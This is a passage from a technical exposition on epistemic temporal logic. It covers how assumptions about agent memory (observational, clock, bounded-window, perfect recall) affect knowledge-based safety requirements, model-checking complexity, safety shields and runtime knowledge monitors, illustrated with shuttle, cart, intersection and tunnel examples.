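At time n, a window of k+1 observations goes back to time n − k, so it includes the signal at time 0 exactly when k is at least n. If k is 9, the requirement holds when the junction is nine steps from the signal and fails when it is ten, although the shuttle enters only on green in both cases. Perfect recall requires storing n+1 observations, while the shuttle itself stores only one bit, however long the track is.

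The shuttle cannot use the clock to tell the two runs apart because it reaches the junction at the same time in both. The robot that moved at every tick could work out its position from the time, but the shuttle needs to know about an earlier event that changes neither its arrival time nor what it currently observes.

The failures in the table are false alarms if the question is whether this shuttle acts on sufficient information, because the analyst has left out the bit that the shuttle uses to decide. A shuttle with no memory beyond the marker would have to do the same thing in both runs, so it could not behave like this one.

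Assuming too little memory can instead hide a fault when the requirement is act-when-known. Let ψ be "the signal was green and the shuttle is at the junction", and suppose a faulty shuttle always stops at the junction. Under perfect recall, it knows ψ when it reaches the junction in the green run, so it violates G(K ψ → act) by stopping. Under observational semantics, it never knows ψ, so it satisfies the formula. An analyst who uses observational semantics for both requirements would therefore report a fault in the working shuttle and miss the fault in this one.

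The memory assumption also changes the verdict on a rule about asking. Suppose the shuttle must radio the control room at the junction if it does not know the colour. The shuttle with the stored bit never radios. This is correct under machine-state semantics and perfect recall, but violates the rule under observational semantics. A shuttle that always radios would satisfy the rule under every view, but under perfect recall all its calls would be unnecessary.

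### When knowing first is the same as being safe

The false alarms disappear once the view includes everything the policy uses. The result needs three conditions:

- Whether the agent acts depends only on its memory m and its current observation.
- φ concerns the state of the world at the moment of action, or something that happened earlier.
- R contains every run the policy can produce and no others.

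Under machine-state semantics for m, and under any finer view, G(act → K φ) then holds if and only if G(act → φ) holds, so requiring the agent to know φ before it acts is equivalent to the plain safety requirement that φ is true whenever it acts.

For machine-state semantics, this follows from the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, which Moses proves, if we take the local state to be m together with the current observation. The monotonicity rule extends the result to every finer view.

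In the shuttle example, the shuttle sees the same marker when it enters and when it stops, so its current observation alone does not determine whether it enters. The MCK robot's current reading does determine whether it halts. All five views are therefore fine enough for that robot, and its know-before-acting requirement could not have failed under any of them.

An engineer who has proved plain safety over all of a policy's runs has therefore also proved that the agent knows before it acts. The knowledge requirement is still useful while the engineer is designing the policy, because the engineer can use it to work out what information the memory has to contain.

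The condition on R matters in two ways. If an analyst leaves out runs that the policy can produce, the two formulas still agree, but they describe a smaller system than the one the machine will operate in. Suppose a shuttle ignores the signal and always enters. If every test run begins with green, the shuttle meets both requirements without using its bit of memory. Including the red runs corrects this, because the shuttle fails both requirements there. Adding runs of other policies to R can make the two formulas disagree.

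The principle also applies when φ is about the future, but the result can be trivial. Suppose that acting opens a barrier and φ is "the barrier will be open at the next step". The agent knows φ whenever it acts, because it is about to open the barrier. A precondition about the present or the past cannot become true in this way.

Any deterministic policy meets the condition if the analyst counts all of its memory and observation. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) applies the principle to deterministic protocols in which processes can learn from a message not arriving. Policies that sample their actions, so that every act is possible in every state, do not meet the condition. Analyzing them requires probability thresholds like those in *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020).

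*Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) considers agents that can fail in arbitrary ways, including by perceiving events that never happened. An agent that might be faulty in this way can never know that an event has taken place, because the event is missing from some run that looks the same to it. The equivalence does not make plain safety achievable here, because an agent that acts on what it perceives also acts in the run where the perception is false. The paper therefore uses a weaker condition, under which the agent knows that if it is working correctly, the event happened, which amounts to a belief that can be false.

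Moses extends the principle to agents that must act in a fixed order. Suppose ψ is a precondition of the first agent's action and, once true, stays true. When the third agent acts, it must know that the second knows that the first knows ψ, and longer sequences require longer chains of knowledge. The proof requires each agent to remember whether it has acted. Moses notes that one extra bit per agent is enough, whereas perfect recall can require a great deal of storage. If the agents must act simultaneously, any precondition must be common knowledge among them, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

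### Counting runs of other policies

Suppose a second version of the shuttle's software stores 1 for red and 0 for green, and enters the junction on 0. Both versions enter only on green. An analyst who does not know which version is installed might include the runs of both in R. Plain safety still holds in every run, but under machine-state semantics neither version knows that the signal was green, because a stored 1 could have come from a green signal in the original version or a red one in the reversed version.

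The equivalence fails because the local state no longer determines whether the shuttle enters. Under perfect recall, the shuttle still knows the colour, because the log contains the green signal itself. The meaning of a stored bit depends on the rule for setting it, which is part of the policy.

Logicians who study strategies face the same choice about which runs to count. Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, distinguish an informed semantics, under which agents know one another's strategies and rule out any history that does not fit them, from an uninformed semantics. Under the uninformed semantics, agents consider every history that matches their observations, including those in which they depart from their own strategy. The epistemic extensions of the main strategic logics that Maubert and Murano knew of used the uninformed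 semantics, while research on designing distributed strategies automatically had mostly used the informed one, often without making this clear.

Maubert and Murano defend the assumption that an agent does not know its own strategy when it carries the strategy out step by step and has no access to what the strategy would have prescribed in other circumstances. They also show how an agent with synchronous perfect recall can come to know its strategy by remembering its own actions, an observation they credit to Puchala. If two histories look the same to such an agent, its strategy prescribes the same action at each step of both. The agent also remembers taking the same actions in both, so either both histories follow the strategy or neither does.

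That argument uses the whole history and assumes that the agent never changes its strategy or its sensors. An agent that remembers only its last few actions cannot always rule out that it departed from its strategy earlier. An analyst who gives an agent a short memory therefore has to decide separately whether the agent knows its strategy.

Perfect recall does not let an agent know what other agents will do, either. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) assume perfect recall throughout *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, and give an example in which agent a chooses between two actions, one leading to p and the other to q. Agent a's strategy is to choose the one that leads to p, and agent b can see everything that has happened so far. If b knows a's strategy, b knows that p will hold next. Otherwise, b knows only that p or q will hold.

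Their model can also specify whether a knows that b knows a's strategy. They apply it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have incomplete information. If b knows a's strategy, b can learn something new by watching what a plays. In the situation they analyse, a can play safely only if a knows that b will make this inference. So a must know, among other things, that b knows a's strategy, and even perfect memory of past moves would not provide that knowledge.

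In the model, an agent may not know φ and also not know that it does not know φ, because it considers possible a situation in which it knows more about the others' strategies and therefore knows φ. It then cannot reliably follow the rule "ask if you do not know". This problem does not arise when all strategies are common knowledge.

*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) lets the analyst choose in the formula which strategies an agent's knowledge takes into account. Its system contains the runs of many strategies. One operator expresses what an agent knows given its own current strategy, and another adds the strategy of a second agent. The analyst can then compare what the shuttle's bit reveals with and without knowledge of the software version.

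### Which policies a memory allows

The memory assumption matters most when an engineer has not yet chosen a policy. If the shuttle's memory is a window with k less than n, its local state at the junction is the same in both runs, so any deterministic policy must act the same way in both. Only policies that always stop are then safe. One stored bit is enough for the shuttle to follow the policy that enters on green.

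The equivalence result implies that a safe policy can act only where its own memory carries the information that φ. A better memory never removes points where a safe policy could act, and it may add some. But it can also require more than a real machine has. Huang and van der Meyden note that under perfect recall a knowledge-based program may have no finite-state implementation, even if its knowledge tests contain no temporal operators. They therefore restrict their synthesis tool to programs that terminate.

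### Vehicles that go only when they know

*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) designs rules for vehicles that communicate by radio and share a road junction without traffic lights. Each vehicle queues in a lane and has an intended exit. In every round, the vehicle at the front of each queue either goes or waits. Two moves are incompatible if making them at the same time would cause a collision. A protocol must never send vehicles with incompatible moves at the same time, and it must ensure that every vehicle that reaches the front eventually goes.

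A vehicle can sense its lane, its exit and whether it is at the front. Its local state is this reading plus the contents of its memory, as in machine-state semantics. The designers start from a policy for the whole junction, which specifies the permitted moves in each round and never permits two that conflict. A traffic light on a fixed cycle is the simplest such policy. Each vehicle then follows a knowledge-based program in which it goes if it knows that it is at the front and that its move is permitted, and otherwise waits.

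The program is safe because anything a vehicle knows is true. If two vehicles go in the same round, both moves are permitted, so the moves are compatible. If the vehicles know the time, the program has only one implementation.

Alpturer and colleagues also prove a converse, that every safe protocol that lets only vehicles at the front go implements the knowledge-based program for some junction policy. That policy permits exactly the moves the vehicles make under the protocol, and by the equivalence result, a vehicle that goes knows that its move is permitted. A designer who starts from knowledge therefore does not exclude any such protocol.

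A traffic light often makes vehicles wait when the junction is clear. An improved program keeps the junction policy but also lets a vehicle make a move the policy does not permit, if the vehicle knows that its move is compatible with the moves of every vehicle that is going and has priority over it. Vehicles with permitted moves have priority over the others, which are ranked by a rotating order of lanes.

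Alpturer and colleagues prove that the improved program is optimal for the information available, provided the vehicles know the time, the permitted moves from their own lane and which lane has priority. This means that no safe protocol with the same sensors and messages beats it. One protocol beats another if, given the same arrivals and failures, it always sends every vehicle the other sends and at least one more in the first round where they send different vehicles.

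The outcome depends heavily on what information the vehicles send one another. Without messages or stored memory, a vehicle has only its current reading and the time (clock semantics), so it has to allow for every move that a vehicle with priority might make. If the designers start from a policy that permits nothing, the best protocol then amounts to a set of traffic lights, even though traffic lights appear nowhere in the program.

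In the other version, each vehicle at the front broadcasts its lane and intended exit, and the vehicles remember only the current round's broadcasts. Suppose lane A has priority and a vehicle in lane B wants to go straight. A vehicle in A would block it by going straight but not by turning right. Without messages, the vehicle in B must wait because a vehicle in A might go straight. If it hears that the vehicle in A is turning right, it knows that both can go. Alpturer and colleagues find that these broadcasts let many more vehicles go at once when the junction is crowded.

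If every vehicle has a radio and radios never fail, the vehicle in B knows when it hears nothing that nobody is at the front of lane A, so it can go. If a transmitter might be broken, someone may be there even though the vehicle in B hears nothing, so it has to allow for every move from lane A. Alpturer and colleagues treat older vehicles without radios in essentially the same way as vehicles with broken transmitters.

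Even a perfectly designed program can make a vehicle wait when it could safely go, because the vehicle does not know that going is safe. Without messages, no protocol can eliminate this unnecessary waiting in general. If every vehicle broadcasts its entire local state in every round and no radio fails, any protocol that is optimal in the round-by-round sense eliminates it. Alpturer and colleagues point to similar work by Moses and Patkin on computer processes that take turns using a shared resource. Moses and Patkin noticed that Lamport's Bakery algorithm, a standard solution, sometimes kept a process waiting when it could have gone ahead, and they used an analysis of knowledge to improve the algorithm.

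Alpturer and colleagues show that a simpler standard than the round-by-round comparison would be too weak. That standard would call a protocol optimal if no other gets every vehicle through at least as early and some vehicle through earlier. It would accept the protocol in their example, which makes a vehicle that arrives at an empty junction wait two rounds for no reason. Two more vehicles with conflicting moves then arrive, and the protocol decides which of them goes first by whether they are aware of the vehicle that was waiting.

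If a rival protocol sent the waiting vehicle through at once, later arrivals would have no evidence that it had been there. They would have to go in the same order whether or not it had come, and in one of those cases a vehicle would go later than under the original protocol. The original therefore counts as optimal by the simpler standard, despite the pointless wait. Letting one vehicle act sooner changes the runs, which changes what the other vehicles can know.

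## Computing what follows from the full history

An agent with synchronous perfect recall gains one observation at every tick, so a controller that reads its sensor ten times a second has 864,000 readings after a day. If the system has finitely many states, a single agent can work out what these readings imply about the present without storing them all. It keeps a list of the states the system could be in now and revises the list after each reading.

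### The states that are still possible

This list is the agent's information set. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the set of final states of all histories the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. An agent with perfect recall knows a fact about the current state exactly when the fact is true in every state in the set.

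To update the set, the agent needs only the old set, the new observation and a model of how the system moves. The update has two steps:

1. Predict: find every state that the system could reach in one step from a state in the old set.
2. Discard: remove every state that would not produce the new observation.

If I is the old set, T(I) is the set of states that can follow it, and [o] is the set of states that produce the observation o, the new set is:

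I′ = T(I) ∩ [o]

For example, staff push a locked cart between four places in a building, starting in the hall. From the hall, the cart goes to the passage or the store. From the passage, it goes to the dock, where it stays. From the store, it goes back to the hall or stays for another tick. The hall and the dock are bright, the passage and the store are dark, and the cart's controller has only a light sensor. The controller may unlock the lid only when it knows that the cart is in the dock.

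| Time | Reading | Reachable in one step | Information set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bright | (start) | hall |
| 1 | dark | passage, store | passage, store |
| 2 | dark | hall, store, dock | store |
| 3 | bright | hall, store | hall |
| 4 | dark | passage, store | passage, store |
| 5 | bright | hall, store, dock | hall, dock |
| 6 | bright | passage, store, dock | dock |

The sensor reads "bright" at times 3, 5 and 6. Under observational semantics, the controller cannot tell the hall from the dock at any of these times. With the full history, it knows at time 3 that the cart is in the hall, is unsure at time 5, and knows at time 6 that the cart is in the dock.

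The update loses no information about the current state, because where the system can go next depends only on where it is now. Every state the update keeps follows some state in the old set, and some history that fits the earlier observations ends in that old state. Adding the new state to that history gives one that fits all the observations so far. Conversely, if a history fits all the observations so far, then without its last state it fits those up to one tick ago. Its second-last state was therefore in the old set, and the update keeps its last state.

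A system with n states has 2ⁿ subsets of its states, so the information set can take at most 2ⁿ values, however long the run. The agent can store it in n bits, one per state.

For the cart, the bound is 16. The true number is smaller, because all the states in an information set must be able to produce the current reading. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), which deals with planning under partial observation, counts only sets of this kind. The cart has six non-empty ones, and five of them occur:

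| Current set | After "dark" | After "bright" |
|---|---|---|
| hall | passage, store | impossible |
| passage, store | store | hall, dock |
| store | store | hall |
| hall, dock | passage, store | dock |
| dock | impossible | dock |

Under machine-state semantics, a controller whose memory has five possible values can therefore know exactly as much about the cart's present position as one with a complete log.

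The set can lose facts about the past. At time 3, the agent can tell from the log that the cart was in the store one tick earlier, but the set contains only "hall". If a rule depends on a past event, the designer has to make the event part of the state, for instance by splitting "hall" into "hall, has visited the store" and "hall, has not". *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) does this in general by tracking pairs of a system state and a state of a small automaton, which records which parts of the formula are true. In one of the paper's examples, a fault causes a single blank reading, and then the readings return to normal. An observer with perfect recall still knows afterward that the fault occurred, while an observer with only the current reading loses this knowledge at the next tick.

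The same method works if the agent's sensors change during a run, the case Barrière and colleagues study. When the agent switches sensors, it discards the states that the new sensor rules out. In their security example, a user who stays at either of two clearance levels never learns a certain secret, but a user who switches from one to the other can. At the first level, the user learns that the state is 4 or 5. At the second, the user learns that it is 5 or 6, so it must be 5, where the secret is true.

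### Belief supports and safety filters

In research on planning, the information set is called the support of the agent's belief. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, an agent takes actions, the system changes state with known probabilities, and the agent receives an observation after each change. The agent's belief is the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) defines the belief's support as the set of states with a probability above zero. This set is the information set if the analyst counts as possible whatever has a positive probability. The only difference is that the prediction step also takes the agent's latest action into account. The agent then knows a fact about the current state when its belief gives that fact a probability of 1.

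To follow a rule that must never fail, an agent can use the support instead of the exact probabilities. A proof in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average* (2026) uses a strategy that chooses each action from the support alone. It relies on a family of supports that contain only safe states. For each support in the family, some action guarantees that the next support is also in the family. If the agent's initial support is in the family, taking these actions keeps the agent in safe states with probability 1.

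Engineers use this idea to build shields, which are filters that stop a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds a shield that assigns a set of safe actions to each support, and the agent chooses among them while it learns. The agent must therefore know that an action is safe before taking it. The number of supports grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent cannot tell apart, so the paper assembles the shield from smaller connected shields, each of which limits the size of the supports.

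Requiring certainty can leave the agent with no permitted action. If a camera can mistake any position for any other, however rarely, its readings never remove a state from the support. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several shields for agents whose perception makes errors. On TaxiNet, a benchmark based on an aircraft that taxis by camera, safety could not be guaranteed from any support. On an obstacle benchmark, the support-based shield left the agent stuck almost all the time. Shields that used probabilities still allowed some safe behaviour on TaxiNet. The most cautious of these tracks a range of possible beliefs instead of a single estimate, and it needed too much computation on a third benchmark.

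*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) contrasts its goal, a probabilistic safety guarantee over a limited time, with that of existing POMDP shields, which is safety with probability 1 over an unlimited run. K φ does not allow even a small risk, so an engineer who accepts one needs a probability threshold instead.

### When agents reason about one another

One set of states is no longer enough if a rule mentions what one agent knows about another's knowledge. Deciding whether Alice knows that Bob knows φ requires Bob's information set in every situation that Alice considers possible. Bob's set depends on what he has observed, which Alice may not have seen, so Alice's set must contain pairs of a state and an information set that Bob might have there. A third level of knowledge requires sets of sets of sets. Barrière and colleagues arrange these nested sets as trees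 whose depth is the number of nested knowledge operators in the formula.

The numbers grow quickly. Four states have 16 sets, and those 16 sets have 65,536 sets of sets.

Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* gives an example in which this nesting has no end. A sender holds a message and then releases it, and the message reaches the receiver one or two ticks after the sender last held it. Each agent can see only whether it is holding the message. Two ticks after last holding the message, the sender knows that it has arrived. When the receiver gets the message, it can't tell whether the journey took one tick or two. If it took one, the sender doesn't yet know that the message has arrived. A tick later, the sender knows in either case, so the receiver knows that the sender knows. Each further tick adds exactly one more layer of "the receiver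 knows that the sender knows".

After the message arrives, the physical state never changes again, but the two agents' knowledge of each other keeps growing. No finite collection of sets can therefore represent what they know at every depth of nesting. A formula with a fixed nesting depth needs only finitely many sets, because deeper levels don't affect whether it is true.

Common knowledge involves every depth of nested knowledge at once. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, report that model checking is undecidable for two or more agents with perfect recall if formulas can contain "next", "until" and common knowledge. No algorithm can give the right answer for every finite system and every such formula, though particular systems can still be easy. In the message example, the agents never reach common knowledge that the message has arrived,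 because at any time they have only finitely many layers of knowledge. Engelhardt and colleagues also show that the problem is decidable if agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at the same time.

### What verification costs

Barrière and colleagues describe how a model checker can handle one agent with perfect recall by replacing each state with a pair, the state and the agent's information set. The checker first finds the pairs at which φ is true. It then marks a pair as satisfying K φ if φ is true for every state in that pair's information set. After that, it treats K φ as an ordinary fact and evaluates the rest of the formula with standard methods for temporal logic. The cart has seven such pairs, and "knows that it is in the dock" is true at one of them.

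With n states there may be around n × 2ⁿ pairs, or about 21 million for 20 states. The checker can generate sets as it needs them and keep only a few at a time, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with this much memory, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They may still take exponential time.

Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2019), in *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, settled how hard model checking is under perfect recall, a question that had been open for 20 years. The table gives the complexity results from the extended version, *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024). Linear-time formulas describe one run at a time, while branching-time formulas can also state that some future is possible. The branching-time column is for CTL, a standard branching-time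 logic.

| Semantics | Branching time | Linear time |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Clock | in PSPACE, exact cost open | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall, one agent | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall, alternation depth k | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall with common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable |

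These complexity results are for explicit models, which list every state. Engineers usually write more compact models, such as programs with variables, and n on-off variables can produce 2ⁿ states. On compact models, even the branching-time problem with observational knowledge is PSPACE-complete. An analyst can reduce a bounded window to the observational case by adding the window's contents to the state, but this makes the model larger.

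For the clock semantics, Huang and van der Meyden's checker carries out the prediction step at each tick but not the discarding step, so its set contains every state possible at that time. It uses the current reading only to decide what the agent knows at that tick, and doesn't carry the result forward. For the cart, all four places are possible from time 3 onwards, so from then on the clock adds nothing to what the controller learns from the light sensor.

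Huang and van der Meyden announced that the branching-time problem with a clock was PSPACE-complete, and the 2019 paper repeated the claim. The 2024 version corrects it. The original proof shows only that the problem is at least as hard as each level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes contained in PSPACE.

For linear time, adding K can make checking much harder in practice, even though the table shows no increase in complexity because checking temporal formulas without K is already PSPACE-complete. Engelhardt and colleagues explain that without K, the time needed to check a fixed formula grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and the difficulty comes from long formulas. With K and perfect recall, the problem can be PSPACE-hard even for a fixed formula. This matters because formulas tend to be short in practice and models very large.

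### Towers of exponentials

The alternation depth in the table counts how often nested knowledge operators switch from one agent to another. "Alice knows that she does not know φ" has depth 1, because both operators are about Alice. "Alice knows that Bob does not know the combination" has depth 2. A requirement that one agent know an ordinary fact before acting has depth 1, so it falls in the PSPACE row.

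Each extra switch requires another layer of sets and adds another exponential to the cost. Depth 2 needs an exponential amount of memory (EXPSPACE), depth 3 needs a doubly exponential amount, and so on. Cohen and Lomuscio write the growth as a tower of 2s:

exp₀(x) = x, and expₙ₊₁(x) = 2 to the power expₙ(x)

Starting from x = 5, one exponential gives 32 and two give 4,294,967,296. Three give a number with more than a billion digits.

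A problem is elementary if a tower of exponentials of some fixed height bounds its running time for all inputs. Model checking with perfect recall and several agents is non-elementary, because the height of the tower depends on the formula and has no upper limit. The height is fixed for any particular formula, and few requirements in this literature need more than two or three levels of knowledge about knowledge. But even two levels make model checking infeasible for large models in the worst case.

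### Rules that are easier to check

The time needed to check a formula depends on where "not" appears in it, as well as on its alternation depth. In a positive formula, "not" applies only to basic facts, never to K. Cohen and Lomuscio prove that a positive formula about the past and present can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the system, however many agents' knowledge it nests.

A checker can refute "Alice knows that Bob knows φ" by finding three histories such that Alice can't distinguish the first from the second, Bob can't distinguish the second from the third, and φ is false at the end of the third. The checker can follow the three histories side by side, storing only the current state of each, so it doesn't have to build an information set.

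The know-before-acting requirement is positive when φ is a basic fact, because "act → K φ" means "either the agent does not act or it knows φ". A checker can find a violation by looking for two histories with the same observations, where the agent acts in one and φ is false in the other. With 20 states, there are 400 pairs of states to consider, compared with more than a million possible information sets.

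The act-when-known requirement is negative, because "K φ → act" is equivalent to "not K φ, or act". To find a violation, the checker has to establish that the agent knows φ, which depends on all the histories the agent can't rule out. For negative formulas, Cohen and Lomuscio's bound is exponential in the size of the system, and nesting K more deeply doesn't add further levels of exponentiation.

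The division matches the one for changing memory assumptions. Rules that carry over from coarse views to fine ones are positive, and those that carry over the other way are negative. Checking a know-before-acting requirement under perfect recall is therefore easier than the general results suggest.

Rules about detecting faults, such as "if a fault occurs, the observer knows within D ticks that one has occurred", often combine time limits with past events. Bollig and colleagues study a logic for such rules in which nested knowledge operators must all refer to the same agent. They prove that model checking is EXPSPACE-complete. Their lower bound holds even with one agent, one K and no time limits, so the extra complexity over PSPACE comes from combining knowledge with operators about the past. This is compatible with Cohen and Lomuscio's bound, which is polynomial in the size of the system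 but exponential in the length of the formula.

Model checking also stays decidable when formulas describe what would have happened if things had gone differently. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, add these counterfactuals to a logic of knowledge and time with synchronous perfect recall. They use the logic to ask whether a rejected job applicant knows which different attributes would have led to an offer. The applicant does know in a hiring system that reveals the recruiter's preferences after each decision, but in one that keeps them hidden, the applicant knows only that something should have been different.

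### Monitors that track knowledge during a run

A model checker examines all runs in advance, but an engineer may also want to know what an agent knows during a run while it is happening. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe a knowledge monitor that tracks this. The monitor is a finite automaton that reads the agent's observations, and each of its states is an information set. It accepts when φ is true throughout the current set. Bollig proves that it accepts exactly when an agent with synchronous perfect recall knows φ.

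For the cart, the monitor is the five-row table above, and it accepts only when the set is "dock". If φ is about the past or the future, Bollig first builds an automaton that runs alongside the system and tracks whether φ is true. The monitor's sets then contain states of this larger automaton. If φ itself contains K, the construction must start from an automaton that already includes another monitor, which again produces the tower of exponentials.

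Bollig uses monitors to detect hidden errors. In his simplest examples, the normal reading is p and the error is invisible. In one system, the reading changes to r two ticks after an error and stays there, so the observer always finds out within two ticks. In another, the reading eventually changes, but the delay can be any length, so the observer is certain to find out but no deadline holds for every run. In a third, the reading never changes, so the observer never learns of the error. If the hidden event is a secret instead of an error, the designer wants this third system.

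Detecting errors and confirming their absence are equally hard for a single observer. Bollig proves that an observer knows of every error within D ticks if and only if, in a run with no errors, it always knows that none had occurred up to D ticks ago.

A monitor can require much less computation than model checking because it follows only one run. For each reading, it makes one prediction and does one round of discarding, and it does not have to construct all the possible sets beforehand.

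The monitor's conclusions depend on the model being right. Suppose the cart reaches the dock at time 5 and somebody pushes it straight back into the hall, which the model excludes. The sensor reads "bright" again at time 6, the information set shrinks to "dock", and the controller unlocks the lid in the hall. Some errors in the model can be detected because they make the set empty. For example, if the first two readings are both "bright", no run of the model fits them. But when the cart is pushed back into the hall, the set is not empty, so the controller cannot detect the error.

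### Short programs that need more reasoning

An agent can also use information sets to run a knowledge-based program directly. At each test of K φ, it checks whether φ is true throughout its current set. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) compares such programs with standard policies, which can branch only on the result of the latest test or observation.

In their example, an agent has to get three components working. The knowledge-based program has the same two instructions for each component:

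- If you do not know whether the component works, test it.
- If you know that it does not work, repair it.

Suppose the agent knows at the start that component 1 works only if components 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of those two is broken. It can infer that component 1 is broken, so it repairs that component without testing it. It then tests component 2. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, and the agent repairs it without a test. If component 2 is broken, the agent repairs it and then has to test component 3.

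A standard policy can do the same, but its author has to work out these inferences in advance and write a separate branch for each result. If the agent starts with different information, the author may need to write a different policy, while the knowledge-based program stays the same.

Every knowledge-based program has an equivalent standard policy for a given starting point, but Lang and Zanuttini prove that the policy may have to be exponentially longer. For programs without loops, they assume that small circuits cannot solve all problems in the class NP. The knowledge-based program in this proof finds out whether a logical formula hidden in the starting state has a solution, and constructs one if it does. A short loop-free standard policy for the same task would give small circuits for deciding whether such formulas have solutions, which would contradict the assumption.

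With loops, the result needs no such assumption. Lang and Zanuttini give a knowledge-based program whose length is polynomial in n, the number of on-off variables, but which runs for 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps before it stops. A short standard policy cannot run that long and still stop. Its situation at any step consists of its place in the code and the values of the variables, so there are only 2ⁿ situations for each place, and a policy that repeats a situation never stops. The knowledge-based program can run for longer because its tests depend on the information set, and 2ⁿ states have 2^(2ⁿ) subsets.

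The drawback of a knowledge-based program is that the agent has to reason while running it. An agent following a standard policy finds its next action by looking at the latest result, but one running a knowledge-based program has to work out what follows from everything it has learned. Verifying in advance that a knowledge-based program with loops reaches its goal is EXPSPACE-hard, and so is deciding whether there is a program of a given length that reaches the goal.

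An engineer can therefore do the reasoning beforehand and store a long policy, or store a short program and leave the reasoning to the agent. Rosenschein and Kaelbling did the reasoning beforehand for their robots.

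## Remembering only the last few observations

When several agents reason about one another under perfect recall, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the computation needed for model checking. Belardinelli and colleagues propose an approximation that needs less computation, in which every agent remembers only its last k+1 observations. They define CTLK with bounded recall, a logic for such agents, and build a model checker for it.

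### Knowledge from a window

CTLK adds K to the branching-time logic CTL, so it can express that some path leads to a point where an agent knows φ. It also has operators for what everyone in a group knows and for what the group would know if its members pooled their information, but none for common knowledge.

Let hᵢ[n] be agent i's observation at position n of a history h, and let |h| be the length of h. If two histories h and h′ each contain at least k+1 observations, agent i can't distinguish them when:

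hᵢ[|h| − j] = h′ᵢ[|h′| − j] for every j from 0 to k

This relation is k-bounded indistinguishability. The formula counts back from the end of each history, so the two histories can have different lengths. An agent with a full window therefore generally can't tell what time it is. K has its usual meaning under this relation.

In this logic, an agent's knowledge, its protocol (the list of actions it may take) and the truth of atoms (basic facts with no logical operators) can all depend on what is in the window. For example, the atom "the train has waited for three ticks" might be true when the last three recorded states are all "waiting".

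The main theorem is about positive existential formulas, which contain atoms, "and", "or", knowledge operators and statements that some path exists, but no "not". If such a formula holds with window k, it also holds with window k+1, and therefore with every longer window and under perfect recall. An analyst can start with a short window and lengthen it until the formula holds. A formula that fails with a short window may still hold with a longer one.

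The proof assumes that a true atom stays true when older observations are added to the history. For example, an atom that is true of the last three observations must also be true of the last four. "The window contains a red signal" meets this condition, but "the window contains no red signal" does not, because the older observation might be red. The proof does not require atoms to stay true as new observations arrive, so "the train is in the tunnel" can become false when the train leaves.

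The proof also uses the same path for both window lengths, which works only if a longer window leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged. Suppose a train must leave if its window shows three ticks of waiting, and may otherwise keep waiting. A window of two observations never shows three ticks, so the train can wait for four in a row, which it can't do with a window of three. The positive existential formula "On some path the train waits for four ticks in a row" is therefore true with the shorter window and false with the longer one. The theorem needs the same condition as the monotonicity rule, that the set of runs stays the same.

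The know-before-acting requirement applies to every path, so it is not an existential formula. But the monotonicity rule is enough to show that if the requirement holds for a shorter window, it also holds for a longer one.

### The train and the tunnel

Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate the logic with two trains whose circular tracks share a tunnel that fits one train. A controller admits waiting trains at random. A train that has waited for three ticks drops its request and leaves the queue.

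The formula is true if some path leads to a point where a train has waited for three ticks and may still be in the tunnel later. It holds under perfect recall. With a bounded window, the result depends on k, because the train needs three observations to register three ticks of waiting. If k is 0 or 1, the atom "has waited for three ticks" is never true, so the formula fails. The formula doesn't contain the knowledge operator K, so the window changes the result through that atom, not through what the train knows.

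### What a longer window costs

If an agent has L possible observations, a full window of k+1 observations can have L^(k+1) different contents. Three agents with ten possible observations each have up to 1,000 combinations of window contents when each remembers only its current observation, and up to a trillion when each remembers its last four, including the current one.

For compact models, Belardinelli and colleagues prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete if k is fixed, the same complexity as under observational semantics. If k can vary, they give an upper bound of EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Both are far lower than the non-elementary complexity of perfect recall. Their introduction explains that the perfect-recall problem is decidable without common knowledge. Since their logic leaves out common knowledge, this is more accurate than their closing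 remarks, which call the problem undecidable.

Their tool, MCMAS-BR, extends the model checker MCMAS. It stores each agent's window as a queue, adding the newest state and deleting the oldest. In one experiment, a sender transmits random numbers from 1 to N over an unreliable channel. The receiver sends an acknowledgement if it gets N different numbers in N consecutive steps, so it has to remember the recent ones. The other experiment uses the tunnel with more trains. The table gives the time in seconds the tool took to build each model.

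| Window k | Transmission, N = 3 | Transmission, N = 4 | Tunnel, 10 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.123 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.277 | 66.791 | 1.918 |
| 3 | 10.385 | 114.8 | 13.14 |
| 4 | 503.584 | at least 5,000 | not reported |

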